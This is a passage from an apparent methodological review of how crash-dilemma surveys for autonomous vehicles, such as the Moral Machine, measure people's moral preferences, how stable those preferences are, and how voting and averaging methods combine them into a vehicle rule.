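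For example, suppose that in crash dilemmas, 60 per cent of people care most about who is crossing legally and consider age only to break a tie, in favour of the older group. The other 40 per cent always spare the younger group.

| Who crosses legally | Share of dilemmas | The 60 per cent spare | The 40 per cent spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups or neither | 50% | The older group | The younger group |
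| Only the younger group | 25% | The younger group | The younger group |
| Only the older group | 25% | The older group | The younger group |

The majority spares the younger group in a quarter of dilemmas and the minority does so every time. Together they spare the younger group in 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100, or 55 per cent of cases, and the older group in the other 45 per cent. The AMCE of youth is therefore +0.10, although 60 per cent of people would spare the older group if everything else were equal. The minority has more influence on the average because its members always decide by age.

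Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but dispute the conclusion. They point out that voters choose between whole candidates, so an attribute matters only if it is important enough to change a vote. Most voters are right-handed, and perhaps nearly all of them would pick a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one. But handedness would hardly ever decide an election, and its AMCE would rightly be close to zero. If an experiment resembles a real election, the AMCE equals the average effect of an attribute on a candidate's share of the vote, however much voters disagree. The defenders also warn against reading the AMCE as the percentage of people who prefer an attribute. Typical surveys collect too few answers from each person to estimate that percentage, and asking people directly would work better.

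Both sides are right about different questions. A manufacturer who wants to know how often the public would approve of a car's decisions needs a measure similar to a vote share, which should take strength of preference into account. An AMCE does not show how many people reject distinctions by age, so a legislator who wants to know that needs a count of people.

Even the manufacturer would need the survey's dilemmas to resemble real crashes. In the example, if the two groups always had the same legal status, people would spare the younger group 40 per cent of the time and the AMCE would be −0.20, compared with +0.40 if their legal status always differed. The site's designers chose the mix of dilemmas, and they write that the frequency of real dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate.

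For the large effects, though, most users are very unlikely to hold the opposite preference. Someone who leans towards older people spares the younger group at most half the time, and someone who leans towards the young spares it at most every time. For the younger group to be spared 74.5 per cent of the time overall, at least 49 per cent of users must lean towards the young, if each user counts equally. The preference could therefore be a minority view only if almost everyone who held it always spared the younger group, which is very unlikely. With an AMCE of 0.06, the same calculation requires only 6 per cent of users to lean towards inaction. The published average for inaction is so precise that chance cannot explain it, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what most users think.

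### Weights for individual users

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* analyzes individual users with the hierarchical Bayesian method. The researchers translate the characters and their circumstances into 18 abstract features, so that a female doctor counts both as female and as a doctor. Each user has a weight for every feature, and the model groups users, for example by country. It also lets the weights correlate, so if people who value infants also tend to value pregnant women, an answer about one helps estimate the weight on the other.

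To illustrate the method, the researchers use 1,287 answers from 99 random users from Denmark. They chart the group norm, the correlations and the weights of three users they consider representative, and note that these three differ. But the model has 18 weights for each person, or 1,782 in all, which is more than the number of answers, and it also has to estimate 189 numbers describing the group. The estimated spread must therefore depend heavily on the assumed normal curve and the researchers' prior, so it is weak evidence about how many Danes would oppose a particular rule.

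The prediction test is more informative. From 10,000 users who had finished at least one session, the researchers drew samples of between 4 and 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights for everyone, with a separate weight for each character;
- one set of weights for everyone, using the abstract features;
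- separate weights for each person, with no information from the group.

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. The two models with common weights also improved, but the model that treated each person in isolation did not, because it did not use other people's answers. The researchers attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the common-weight models to differences between individuals, and its advantage over the isolated model to what members of a group share. They plot the accuracies as curves and give no percentages in the text, so the size of these gains is hard to judge.

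Even so, the improvement in accuracy over common weights is good evidence that users differ in more than consistency. A prediction counts as correct if the model picks the option the user chose, and scaling all of a user's weights up or down never changes which option scores higher. The improvement must therefore come from differences in the relative importance of the features. However, this evidence covers only a single session, in which a user may keep applying a rule she adopted on the first screen.

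The researchers also found signs of hesitation. They estimated weights for 1,727 American users and compared the model's predictions with the time each of 22,451 decisions took, leaving out those over two minutes. Users were slower when the model gave the two outcomes nearly equal chances. If the close predictions had come only from firm opinions that the model did not capture, those users would have had little reason to take longer, so some of the variation that a pooled model leaves unexplained is probably indecision. How much is unclear. The paper does not address how to combine the individual weights into a rule, but refers to a voting system built on the same data.

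### Who chose to play

Most users who gave their details were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The sample's enormous size does not make it representative. The standard error on the age effect is 0.0008, but that figure covers only random variation among the kind of people who visit such a website. If 30 per cent of the public found it repugnant to choose victims by age and were a tenth as likely as others to use the site, they would make up about 4 per cent of users, however many answers the site collected.

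Awad and colleagues reply that the national results fit established cultural groupings, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise. They also reweighted American users to match census data on gender, age, income and education. All nine effects kept their direction and order except the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring about those four characteristics, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured attitudes, including an aversion to the game itself.

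"The Moral Machine experiment" concedes that policymakers should not treat its data as the final word. It adds that the survey's users probably resemble the technically minded people who will be the first to buy driverless cars. That resemblance makes the data more useful to a manufacturer than to a legislator, who also has to consider pedestrians who will never own a driverless car.

### Equal treatment as a third option

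Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine could not reveal a preference for equality because users always had to sacrifice one group or the other. This objection would apply even to a perfect sample. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, from samples that roughly matched each country's population, how cars should be programmed. Half the questions were about personal features such as age, gender and status, and most of the rest were about the situation, such as the number of people at risk.

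Bigman and Gray randomly assigned some respondents to choose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others had a third option, which was to treat the two groups equally. When there were two answers, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when there were three, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment. About 80 per cent chose to treat children and the elderly equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few.

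The two-answer version gave much the same pattern as the Moral Machine, which suggests that self-selection did not produce the main results. It also gives a real case similar to the handedness example. Almost nine in ten people would save women when gender is the only difference, but gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, where other factors mattered more.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggest that the same policy would look less attractive if it were described as killing children and the elderly indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still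 chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), although 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. As Awad and colleagues note, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording matters, but a fall of 27 points from about 80 per cent would still leave a narrow majority for ignoring age.

Awad and colleagues also point out that a user who rejects distinctions by age could ignore age and decide by something else, such as the traffic light. If everyone had done so, there would have been no age effect. Someone who ignores age spares the younger group about half the time, so at an AMCE of 0.49 no more than 51 per cent of users can have ignored age, well below the 80 per cent who asked for equal treatment in the survey. The two results are compatible, because a person can want cars to ignore age and still save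 the child when a website makes her choose.

The best evidence for the Moral Machine's side comes from a part of the site that the original article did not analyse. After their 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 users who did so leaned clearly towards saving humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, inaction and pedestrians against passengers, the most common choice was equal treatment. The slider and dilemma results clearly differed only on status, where users had favoured executives in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that these users would not want a car to act on.

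Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own earlier choices rather than at the midpoint, which may have discouraged people from moving it all the way to equality. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question, but they had also started from that estimate. They came from the same self-selected group, whereas Bigman and Gray's main samples were closer to the general population. The two sets of direct questions about age therefore gave conflicting results, and the design of each set influenced the answers.

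In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9 per cent preferred one that considered only the situation to one that also considered personal features. But the rejected car took account of age, gender and status together, so respondents could not accept priority for children without also accepting priority for the rich. The result therefore does not settle whether they would let a car consider age alone. There is much less conflict over gender, fitness and status. Both teams found that people mostly choose equal treatment when they have that option, yet an engineer who copied the average forced choices into a car would make it favour women, athletes and executives.

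## How stable one person's moral choices are

Most of the surveys described so far questioned each person only once. A mixed logit fitted to such data can show who wavers from question to question, but not whether a respondent would give the same answers next week. If she is in a mood to judge careless pedestrians harshly on the day of the survey, all her answers will lean the same way, and her mood will look like a lasting difference between her and other people. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask her again. They can also change the question, for instance by telling her that she is in the car, and see whether her answers shift in a predictable direction.

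### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features varied to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

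In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time on average. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. Overall, 53 per cent of answers favoured the first patient. Individuals varied widely, and only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. The measure slightly overstates people's consistency, because someone who tossed a coin each of the 20 times a pair came up would still score about 59 per cent on average.

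The published average and spread for this pair imply that two answers from the same person would differ about 20 per cent of the time, and two answers from different people about 50 per cent of the time. So about 40 per cent of the variation comes from people changing their answers, and the other 60 per cent comes from lasting disagreement between people. For the other two controversial pairs, people changing their answers accounts for about 45 per cent.

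In the Utrecht experiment, two participants who saw the same card gave different answers about 36 per cent of the time. If each participant would have changed her own answer 15 to 20 per cent of the time when shown the card again, instability would account for roughly 40 to 55 per cent of that disagreement. Nobody knows the true rate for crash cards, but the kidney results make it unlikely that differences between people explain all of the 36 per cent.

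Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the pair described above, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They changed their answers most often on pairs where their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who considers two patients equally deserving may choose differently on different days without changing her mind.

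The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6 per cent of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. But the comparison understates the difference, because they built each same-person model from one session and each different-person model from all of a participant's sessions. When they simulated respondents who applied a fixed rule without error, models from separate sessions still agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. Having too few answers per session may therefore explain more than half of the 20-point gap between the same-person figure and perfect agreement.

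Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used dilemmas closer to crash scenarios. For each of six situations, 288 people rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They rated the same situations again about a week later. On average, 14 per cent of ratings moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, and 54 per cent of people had at least one rating that did. The correlation between the two weeks was 0.66. If the ratings were equally noisy in both weeks, about two thirds of the variation between people in a single week reflects lasting differences.

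To check whether people had changed their ratings because they had thought of a better reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the participants a third time. The changes mostly did not last, and people who had switched sides once were more likely to switch again. Those who said they had changed their mind after thinking or talking about a scenario accounted for only about 19 per cent of the switches. Most of the instability in both experiments therefore looks like noise, concentrated on questions people find close.

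### How many repeats are enough

A survey meant only to measure how much apparent disagreement comes from people changing their own answers needs each person to answer the same card twice, preferably on different days. The analyst then compares how often people's two answers match with how often different people's answers match, as in the kidney calculation. If people match themselves 80 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way with 400 respondents and about 8 with 87.

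Finding out whether a particular person has a firm view takes many more answers. Suppose a respondent with a firm view gives her preferred answer 90 per cent of the time, an undecided one gives each answer half the time, and their repeated answers are independent. The analyst classifies someone's view as firm if enough of her answers agree.

| Repeats of one card | Answers that must agree | Undecided people called firm | Firm people called undecided |
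|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| 5 | 4 | 38% | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 11% | 7% |
| 15 | 12 | 4% | 6% |
| 20 | 15 | 4% | 1% |

On these assumptions, about ten repeats is a reasonable minimum, and people with milder preferences would need more. Few respondents will answer every card that many times. Only 35 per cent of the people recruited for the larger kidney study gave all 600 answers, and those who stayed may have been more consistent than those who left. A crash survey could instead show everyone a few contested cards twice and show a smaller group the same cards ten times or more.

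### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Some changes in a person's answers are too regular to be random. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In one, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a survey of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

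Another survey asked 259 people to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to buy different kinds of autonomous car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, but 19 for a car that minimised casualties when respondents imagined it sacrificing them and a family member. Respondents still rated that sacrifice as moral, with an average rating between 54 and 66.

A further 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they would be to buy it. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for purchase. These medians do not show how many people approved of a car they would refuse to buy, because those who gave it high points for morality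 may not be the same people who gave it low points for purchase.

A person can consistently believe that every car should minimise deaths and still prefer her own to protect her, because these are answers to different questions. She can likewise support a tax and hope not to pay it. A rule also changes the behaviour of every car she might meet as a pedestrian, while a purchase changes the protection of one household. Bonnefon and colleagues draw conclusions from this about compulsory settings, but it matters more for measurement, because a choice experiment about buying cars will produce different weights from one about programming them, even with the same people.

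### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Researchers have also varied whose viewpoint respondents take. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* compared three viewpoints with varying numbers of potential victims and concluded that viewpoint strongly determines which action people prefer.

*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, by contrast, found that when pedestrians were set against a car's occupants, respondents' perspective mattered only for judgements of human drivers. People who took the pedestrian's view were likely to accept that a human driver should swerve even when there was only one life on each side (a probability of 0.68). Respondents judged self-driving cars in much the same way from every viewpoint, and found swerving more acceptable when it would save two lives instead of one.

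The two experiments' results may differ partly because of the questions they asked. People asked which action they prefer can give weight to their own survival, while people asked whether an action is acceptable judge it by a standard they would apply to others. That would fit the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, where imagining a relative in the car lowered moral approval but did not overturn it. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

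The car's default path may also affect people's choices. In the first study in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, the pedestrian would die if the car stayed on course. In the second, with 848 people, the car had to be steered into him to kill him. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in each study. The largest change was among people told to deliberate in the control condition, where the share fell from 38.1 to 29.1 per cent. Chance could have produced a gap of this size, because the second study had only about 141 people in each condition.

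These experiments mostly assign different people to different viewpoints. They can show that a viewpoint systematically shifts the average answer, but not how many individuals would change their answer if they switched viewpoints. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism of earlier research on wording, and test the same people on both versions of a question. A crash survey could do the same by asking each respondent to answer as a passenger one week and as a pedestrian the next.

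### Not knowing which person one will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for society without knowing their own position in it, behind a "veil of ignorance". *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested an exercise based on this idea in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people.

In the vehicle version, a car can swerve into a wall and kill its passenger or continue and kill nine pedestrians. Some participants first imagined that they had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the pedestrians, and said what they would want for purely selfish reasons. Swerving would give them a 90 per cent chance of living, and continuing would give them 10 per cent. They then judged the ordinary dilemma without these odds. They were more likely to approve of programming the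 car to minimise deaths than participants who had not done the exercise.

The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's positions, and either might have changed the answers. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes a control for this in one of the 2019 experiments, which had 735 participants. The control group received reversed odds, a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and later favoured minimising deaths less often than the group given an equal chance of being each person.

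The reversed odds also give participants a selfish reason to want the car to continue. Participants in both groups may have repeated their selfish answer when asked the moral question, which would make the groups differ even if their impartiality had not changed. The 2019 paper reports that anchoring on an earlier answer does not explain its effects, but this control alone could not rule out that explanation.

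*Moral Decision Making* objects to the veil-of-ignorance exercise itself because participants must answer selfishly and know the exact odds, which makes their choice a gamble. A person behind a fuller veil would not know her chances. A respondent who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save nine can say so only in the moral judgement that follows the selfish part of the exercise. Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, tried two versions of the veil on vehicle dilemmas and revealed personal and situational information step by step.

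In the later experiments, participants considered a doctor who has one ventilator left and must choose between a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whichever patient gets it will live to 80. Participants in the veil condition first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. In samples of 414 and 1,276 people, this exercise increased support for saving the younger patient and reversed older participants' opposition to doing so. Some disagreement about age may therefore reflect people's own ages more than a settled difference in values. Vehicle surveys that recruit mainly young adults would not detect this.

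Impartial reasoning does not always favour the largest total benefit. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applied the method to principles for an AI assistant. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, reports that participants behind the veil prioritised the least advantaged. The choices were too different from those in the car case for a direct comparison, but they show that the result depends on which principles the researchers offer.

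### Presentation and risk

In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people, whose judgments of which of two acts was more moral could reverse depending on how the question was asked. Someone may therefore rank two crash outcomes one way when comparing them directly and the opposite way when rating each separately. Repeating a question in the same format would not reveal this systematic shift.

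The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* argues that immersive scenes may give engineers more reliable data because they are closer to the situations in which a vehicle will act. But if people respond differently to a written dilemma and an immersive one, the response to the more realistic version is not necessarily the better basis for a rule. A driver's reflex in a vivid scene is evidence of how people behave in an emergency, while an engineer writes the rule months in advance and has time to think.

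Deciding who faces a risk is a different question from deciding who will certainly die. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked participants in four experiments to program their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices depended on how likely each side was to be injured.

A person can choose differently when the risks change without changing her principles. Suppose she wants to minimise expected deaths and must choose between saving the driver and saving five pedestrians. If those she does not save are certain to die, she saves the pedestrians. If each pedestrian would have a 10 per cent chance of dying and the driver a 90 per cent chance, the expected deaths are 0.5 and 0.9, so she saves the driver. Krügel and Uhl's German respondents, who accepted some risk to themselves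 to benefit others in everyday traffic, were likewise answering a different question from one in which somebody must die. Weights estimated from choices between certain deaths may not apply to risks at all, because a person who would never choose to kill a pedestrian may still accept a small increase in the danger to one.

### Which answer a rule could represent

The same person may be a passenger in the morning and a pedestrian at lunch, and a rule for all vehicles applies to her in both roles. An answer she gives only as a passenger, or only as a buyer, reflects part of her interest in that rule. Manufacturers need such answers to forecast sales, but a legislator who based the rule on them would give extra weight to whichever role the survey assigned.

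The best candidate for a person's settled moral view is her judgement of how all vehicles should behave, made after she has seen realistic probabilities and considered the position of each person involved, and repeated on another day. None of these experiments collected such a judgement. The veil-of-ignorance exercise comes closest to treating the positions equally, but a legislator who relies on it assumes that impartial self-interest is the right starting point, which some respondents would dispute.

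On close questions, some people will still have no stable answer for a rule to represent. If a respondent chooses each outcome about half the time over ten or more repeats of the same question, the researcher should record her as undecided. Asking her only once would add a vote to one side, when she might have chosen the other a week later.

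## How the method of combining preferences changes the rule

Even if researchers knew everyone's settled moral weights exactly, they would still have to combine millions of sets of weights into one ranking of paths that a vehicle could use in a fraction of a second. Different methods of combining them can produce opposite instructions from the same weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete procedure and applies it to data from the Moral Machine.

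### Four steps from survey to vehicle

1. **Collect comparisons.** Voters choose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 users of the site.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** Software estimates 23 weights per voter: one for each of the 20 types of character, and one each for the total number of characters, their legal status and whether they are in the car.
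3. **Summarise the voters in one model.** The summary's weights are the plain average of all the voters' weights.
4. **Choose at runtime.** In an emergency, the car uses the summary to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

The models are closely related to the logit model, with normally distributed random terms. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical solution and the law does not determine what it should do.

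Ideally, all 1.3 million voter models would vote on each dilemma, but a car has no time for that. The researchers' third step is therefore to summarize the models in advance. They wanted the summary's predicted rankings to match the voters' rankings as closely as possible, but found no straightforward way to compute such a summary. Instead, they match the voters' average utilities, which leads to averaging the models' weights.

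### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Voting rules often disagree, but Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that the question of which one to use in the fourth step is "moot". Their theorem covers every voting rule that is anonymous (it ignores who cast which vote), neutral (it treats all options alike) and monotonic (ranking an option higher never makes it lose). When the rankings come from a single model like their summary, the option with the highest modelled utility wins or ties for first under every such rule.

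The proof relies on the model's random terms having the same distribution for every path. If the model gives path A a higher utility than path B, any ranking with A above B is at least as likely as the same ranking with A and B swapped. The model therefore predicts at least as many votes for the first ranking as for the second. Under a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, there is then no reason to accept B and reject A.

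Real populations need not have this symmetry. Suppose a car's brakes have failed and it has three paths:

- A: stay on course and kill a jaywalker;
- B: swerve into a wall and kill the passenger;
- C: swerve into the wall, kill the passenger and also wreck a parked car.

In an example with three options, 60 per cent of people rank them A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. *Plurality*, which counts first choices, selects A. So does *Copeland's rule*, which counts how many other options each one beats by majority, because A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. A *Borda count* gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. Among 100 voters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins.

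Suppose a single summary model, built by averaging utilities, replaces these people. If everyone's utilities are 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference, the averages are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. With logit noise, which the theorem also covers, the model ranks B first 46 per cent of the time and A first 37 per cent of the time. Plurality, Copeland's rule and the Borda count now all select B, because averaging has removed the two groups whose rankings made the rules disagree. In effect, the researchers make the collective choice in the third step, before any vote.

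Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a summary using several models might be more accurate, but note that their theorem would not apply to it. Such a summary could represent the 60 per cent and the 40 per cent separately, and the designers would then have to choose and defend a voting rule.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers first tested the second step on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten attributes and five options per dilemma, they ran one Borda count using the true weights and another using the learned weights. The two counts produced the same winner 84.3 per cent of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4 per cent of the time when each had made 100. With 20 attributes and 30 comparisons per voter, the winners matched only 74.6 per cent of the time.

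The average Moral Machine user made about 14 comparisons, from which the software had to estimate 23 weights. With so few answers, many of the estimates would be infinite unless the software limited them, and any limit also affects how much each user counts in the average. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the individual models may be poor but expect much of the noise to cancel out. Their simulations offer some support for this, as doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the 84.3 per cent to 89.3. However, averaging would not remove systematic errors, such as one group's weights being consistently too large.

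To test the third step, the researchers compared the summary's choice with a Borda count over all the voters' models. On artificial data, agreement between the two rose to 93.9 per cent as they added voters. They drew all these voters from one bell curve around a common average, so the test contained no opposed camps. On 3,000 dilemmas using the Moral Machine models, the two choices agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

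These figures are good evidence that averaging the fitted models seldom gives a different result from a Borda count over them. They do not show how often the car would do what most people want, because both calculations use the same uncertain models. They also do not show how often averaging would give a different result from other voting rules.

### Sixty against forty

The result can depend heavily on the method. Suppose a car can either continue and kill two pedestrians or swerve and kill one. Sixty per cent of people mildly favour swerving, with a weight of +1, and the other 40 per cent strongly object to steering a car into someone, with a weight of −3.

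| Method | Result | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60 to 40 for swerving | Swerves |
| Mean weight | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Continues |
| Pooled logit | −0.17 | Continues |
| Mean weight, with everyone's influence equalised | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 | Swerves |
| Median weight | +1 | Swerves |
| Lottery that follows a randomly chosen person | 60 per cent chance of swerving | Swerves six times in ten |

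The pooled logit matches the smaller group's preference because it is based on the share of answers that favour swerving, not the share of people who do. Those who mildly favour swerving choose it 73 per cent of the time, and those who object choose it 5 per cent of the time, so only 46 per cent of all answers favour swerving. If everyone always chose the option they preferred, 60 per cent of answers would favour swerving and the pooled weight would be +0.41.

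All six calculations are correct. A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, while the mean weight lets a minority win if it feels strongly enough. If 60 per cent of people have a weight of +1, the mean turns against swerving once the other 40 per cent's weight falls below −1.5, and the pooled weight does so at about −1.7. Whoever chooses the method decides whether strength of feeling should count, and many legislators would probably want a say in that decision.

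Because of scale, a weight of −3 may also come from people who care no more than the others but answer more consistently. Averaging the weights would then let them decide the outcome. Some methods deliberately give consistent people more influence. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* describes one, CrowdBT, which estimates how reliable each person is and gives inconsistent people's votes less weight. This makes sense when people are judging something that has a right answer, but in a moral survey it would reduce the influence of anyone who is undecided or tired.

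Equalising means rescaling each person's list of weights to the same overall size. This removes differences in consistency, but also real differences in conviction. It also favours people with a single concern. Someone who cares only about age gives it a weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about age and legality gives each about 0.71.

### How averaging treats a minority

In the 60/40 case, the smaller group wins under averaging because its weights are larger. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study what happens to a minority when nobody has larger weights. They analyse Noothigattu and colleagues' averaging step for a population of two groups, assuming that everyone within a group has identical weights. Feffer's (2023) summary of the work explains that they give all the lists of weights the same size so that no individual has undue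 influence.

Each group's weights form an arrow in a space with one dimension for each attribute. If the options vary evenly in every direction, the share of choices on which two groups disagree is proportional to the angle between their arrows, reaching half at 90 degrees and all at 180 degrees. The averaged rule is an arrow somewhere between the two. The fraction of disputed choices it decides the minority's way equals the angle between its arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

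For example, if a minority of 30 per cent is at 90 degrees to the majority, the average has components of 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, which puts it 23 degrees from the majority. The minority therefore wins 23/90, or 26 per cent, of disputes. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that a 30 per cent minority wins |
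|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |
| 94% | 4% |

The minority always gets its way less often than its share of the population would suggest, and least often when the groups disagree most. Two nearly opposite preference vectors largely cancel when averaged, and the remainder points in almost exactly the majority's direction.

Feffer and colleagues' benchmark, proportional influence, is open to dispute. If the two groups voted separately on each dilemma, the minority would lose every time, so it does better under averaging than under majority voting. Real crash options also do not vary evenly in every direction, and real groups are less united than theirs. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this second simplification, but argue that the problem does not disappear when members of a group differ. The problem would shrink or even reverse if the minority had larger weights. A 30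 per cent minority with weights twice the size of the majority's would count as much as a 46 per cent minority with weights the same size as the majority's.

The minority's position gets worse if people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average exactly to its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of reports in which neither group can do better by changing its own. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30 per cent minority, an equilibrium exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86 per cent of choices. Above that level, at least one group can always do better by changing its report.

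Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would not need to coordinate their answers if each knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew neither and had little reason to lie, so the result probably does not describe the existing data. It would matter more if a survey determined the law, because cyclists' groups and motoring organisations could then tell their members how to answer.

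### Medians, lotteries and deliberation

One remedy is to replace the mean with a median, which a few extreme answers cannot move far. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle weight for each attribute separately. No individual can gain by lying under this method, although a group acting together sometimes can. But Feffer and colleagues show that this method does not help the minority in their model, because the middle weight always comes from someone in the majority. Under the *geometric median*, the set of weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's, even an individual can sometimes gain by lying.

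*Randomised dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows her preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since a false answer could only make the rule worse for the person who gives it. A 30 per cent minority gets its way 30 per cent of the time. Economists have nevertheless called such methods "unattractive" because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person chosen. Feffer adds that people may not want to be at the mercy of a stranger.

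The effect of the draw depends on how often it takes place. If a government drew one person for the whole fleet, the 40 per cent in the earlier example would have a 40 per cent chance of deciding every crash for years, and would otherwise decide none. If each car drew a new person in every emergency, each group would decide roughly its share of crashes over time, but two identical crashes could end with different people dead. In either case, the draw might select someone who would spare athletes before everyone else, so a legislator would have to decide in advance which preferences were eligible.

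*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a different kind of lottery for combining people's preferences about AI systems. When one option beats every other by majority, a *maximal lottery* always chooses it. In the 60/40 case, the car would therefore always swerve, and the minority's preference would never be followed. The lottery uses chance only when no option beats every other. Suppose three equal groups rank three paths A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever path the car takes, most people would have preferred another. In this case, a maximal lottery gives each path a one-third chance.

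Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting. People who talk to each other may find a rule that both groups can accept but that the cards did not include, such as lower speeds near crossings. The paper's mathematical analysis cannot show how often this would work, and Feffer and colleagues do not claim that discussion would remove the need to combine views that remain opposed.

### One fitted model behaves like a Borda count

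Researchers who fit a pooled logit are combining preferences as well as estimating them, perhaps without realizing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single model fitted to disagreeing people's comparisons ranks options by Borda count. Here an option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to another option, which gives the same order as the points system. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

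When the model fits the data as well as possible, its average predicted win rate for each option equals the option's actual win rate. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every other option, so an option that won more often must have a higher score.

In the example of the car with failed brakes, path A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with path B and 60 per cent with path C, for an average of 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, for an average of 70 per cent. C's average is 20 per cent. A pooled logit fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B first and predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose B over A, when only 40 per cent would.

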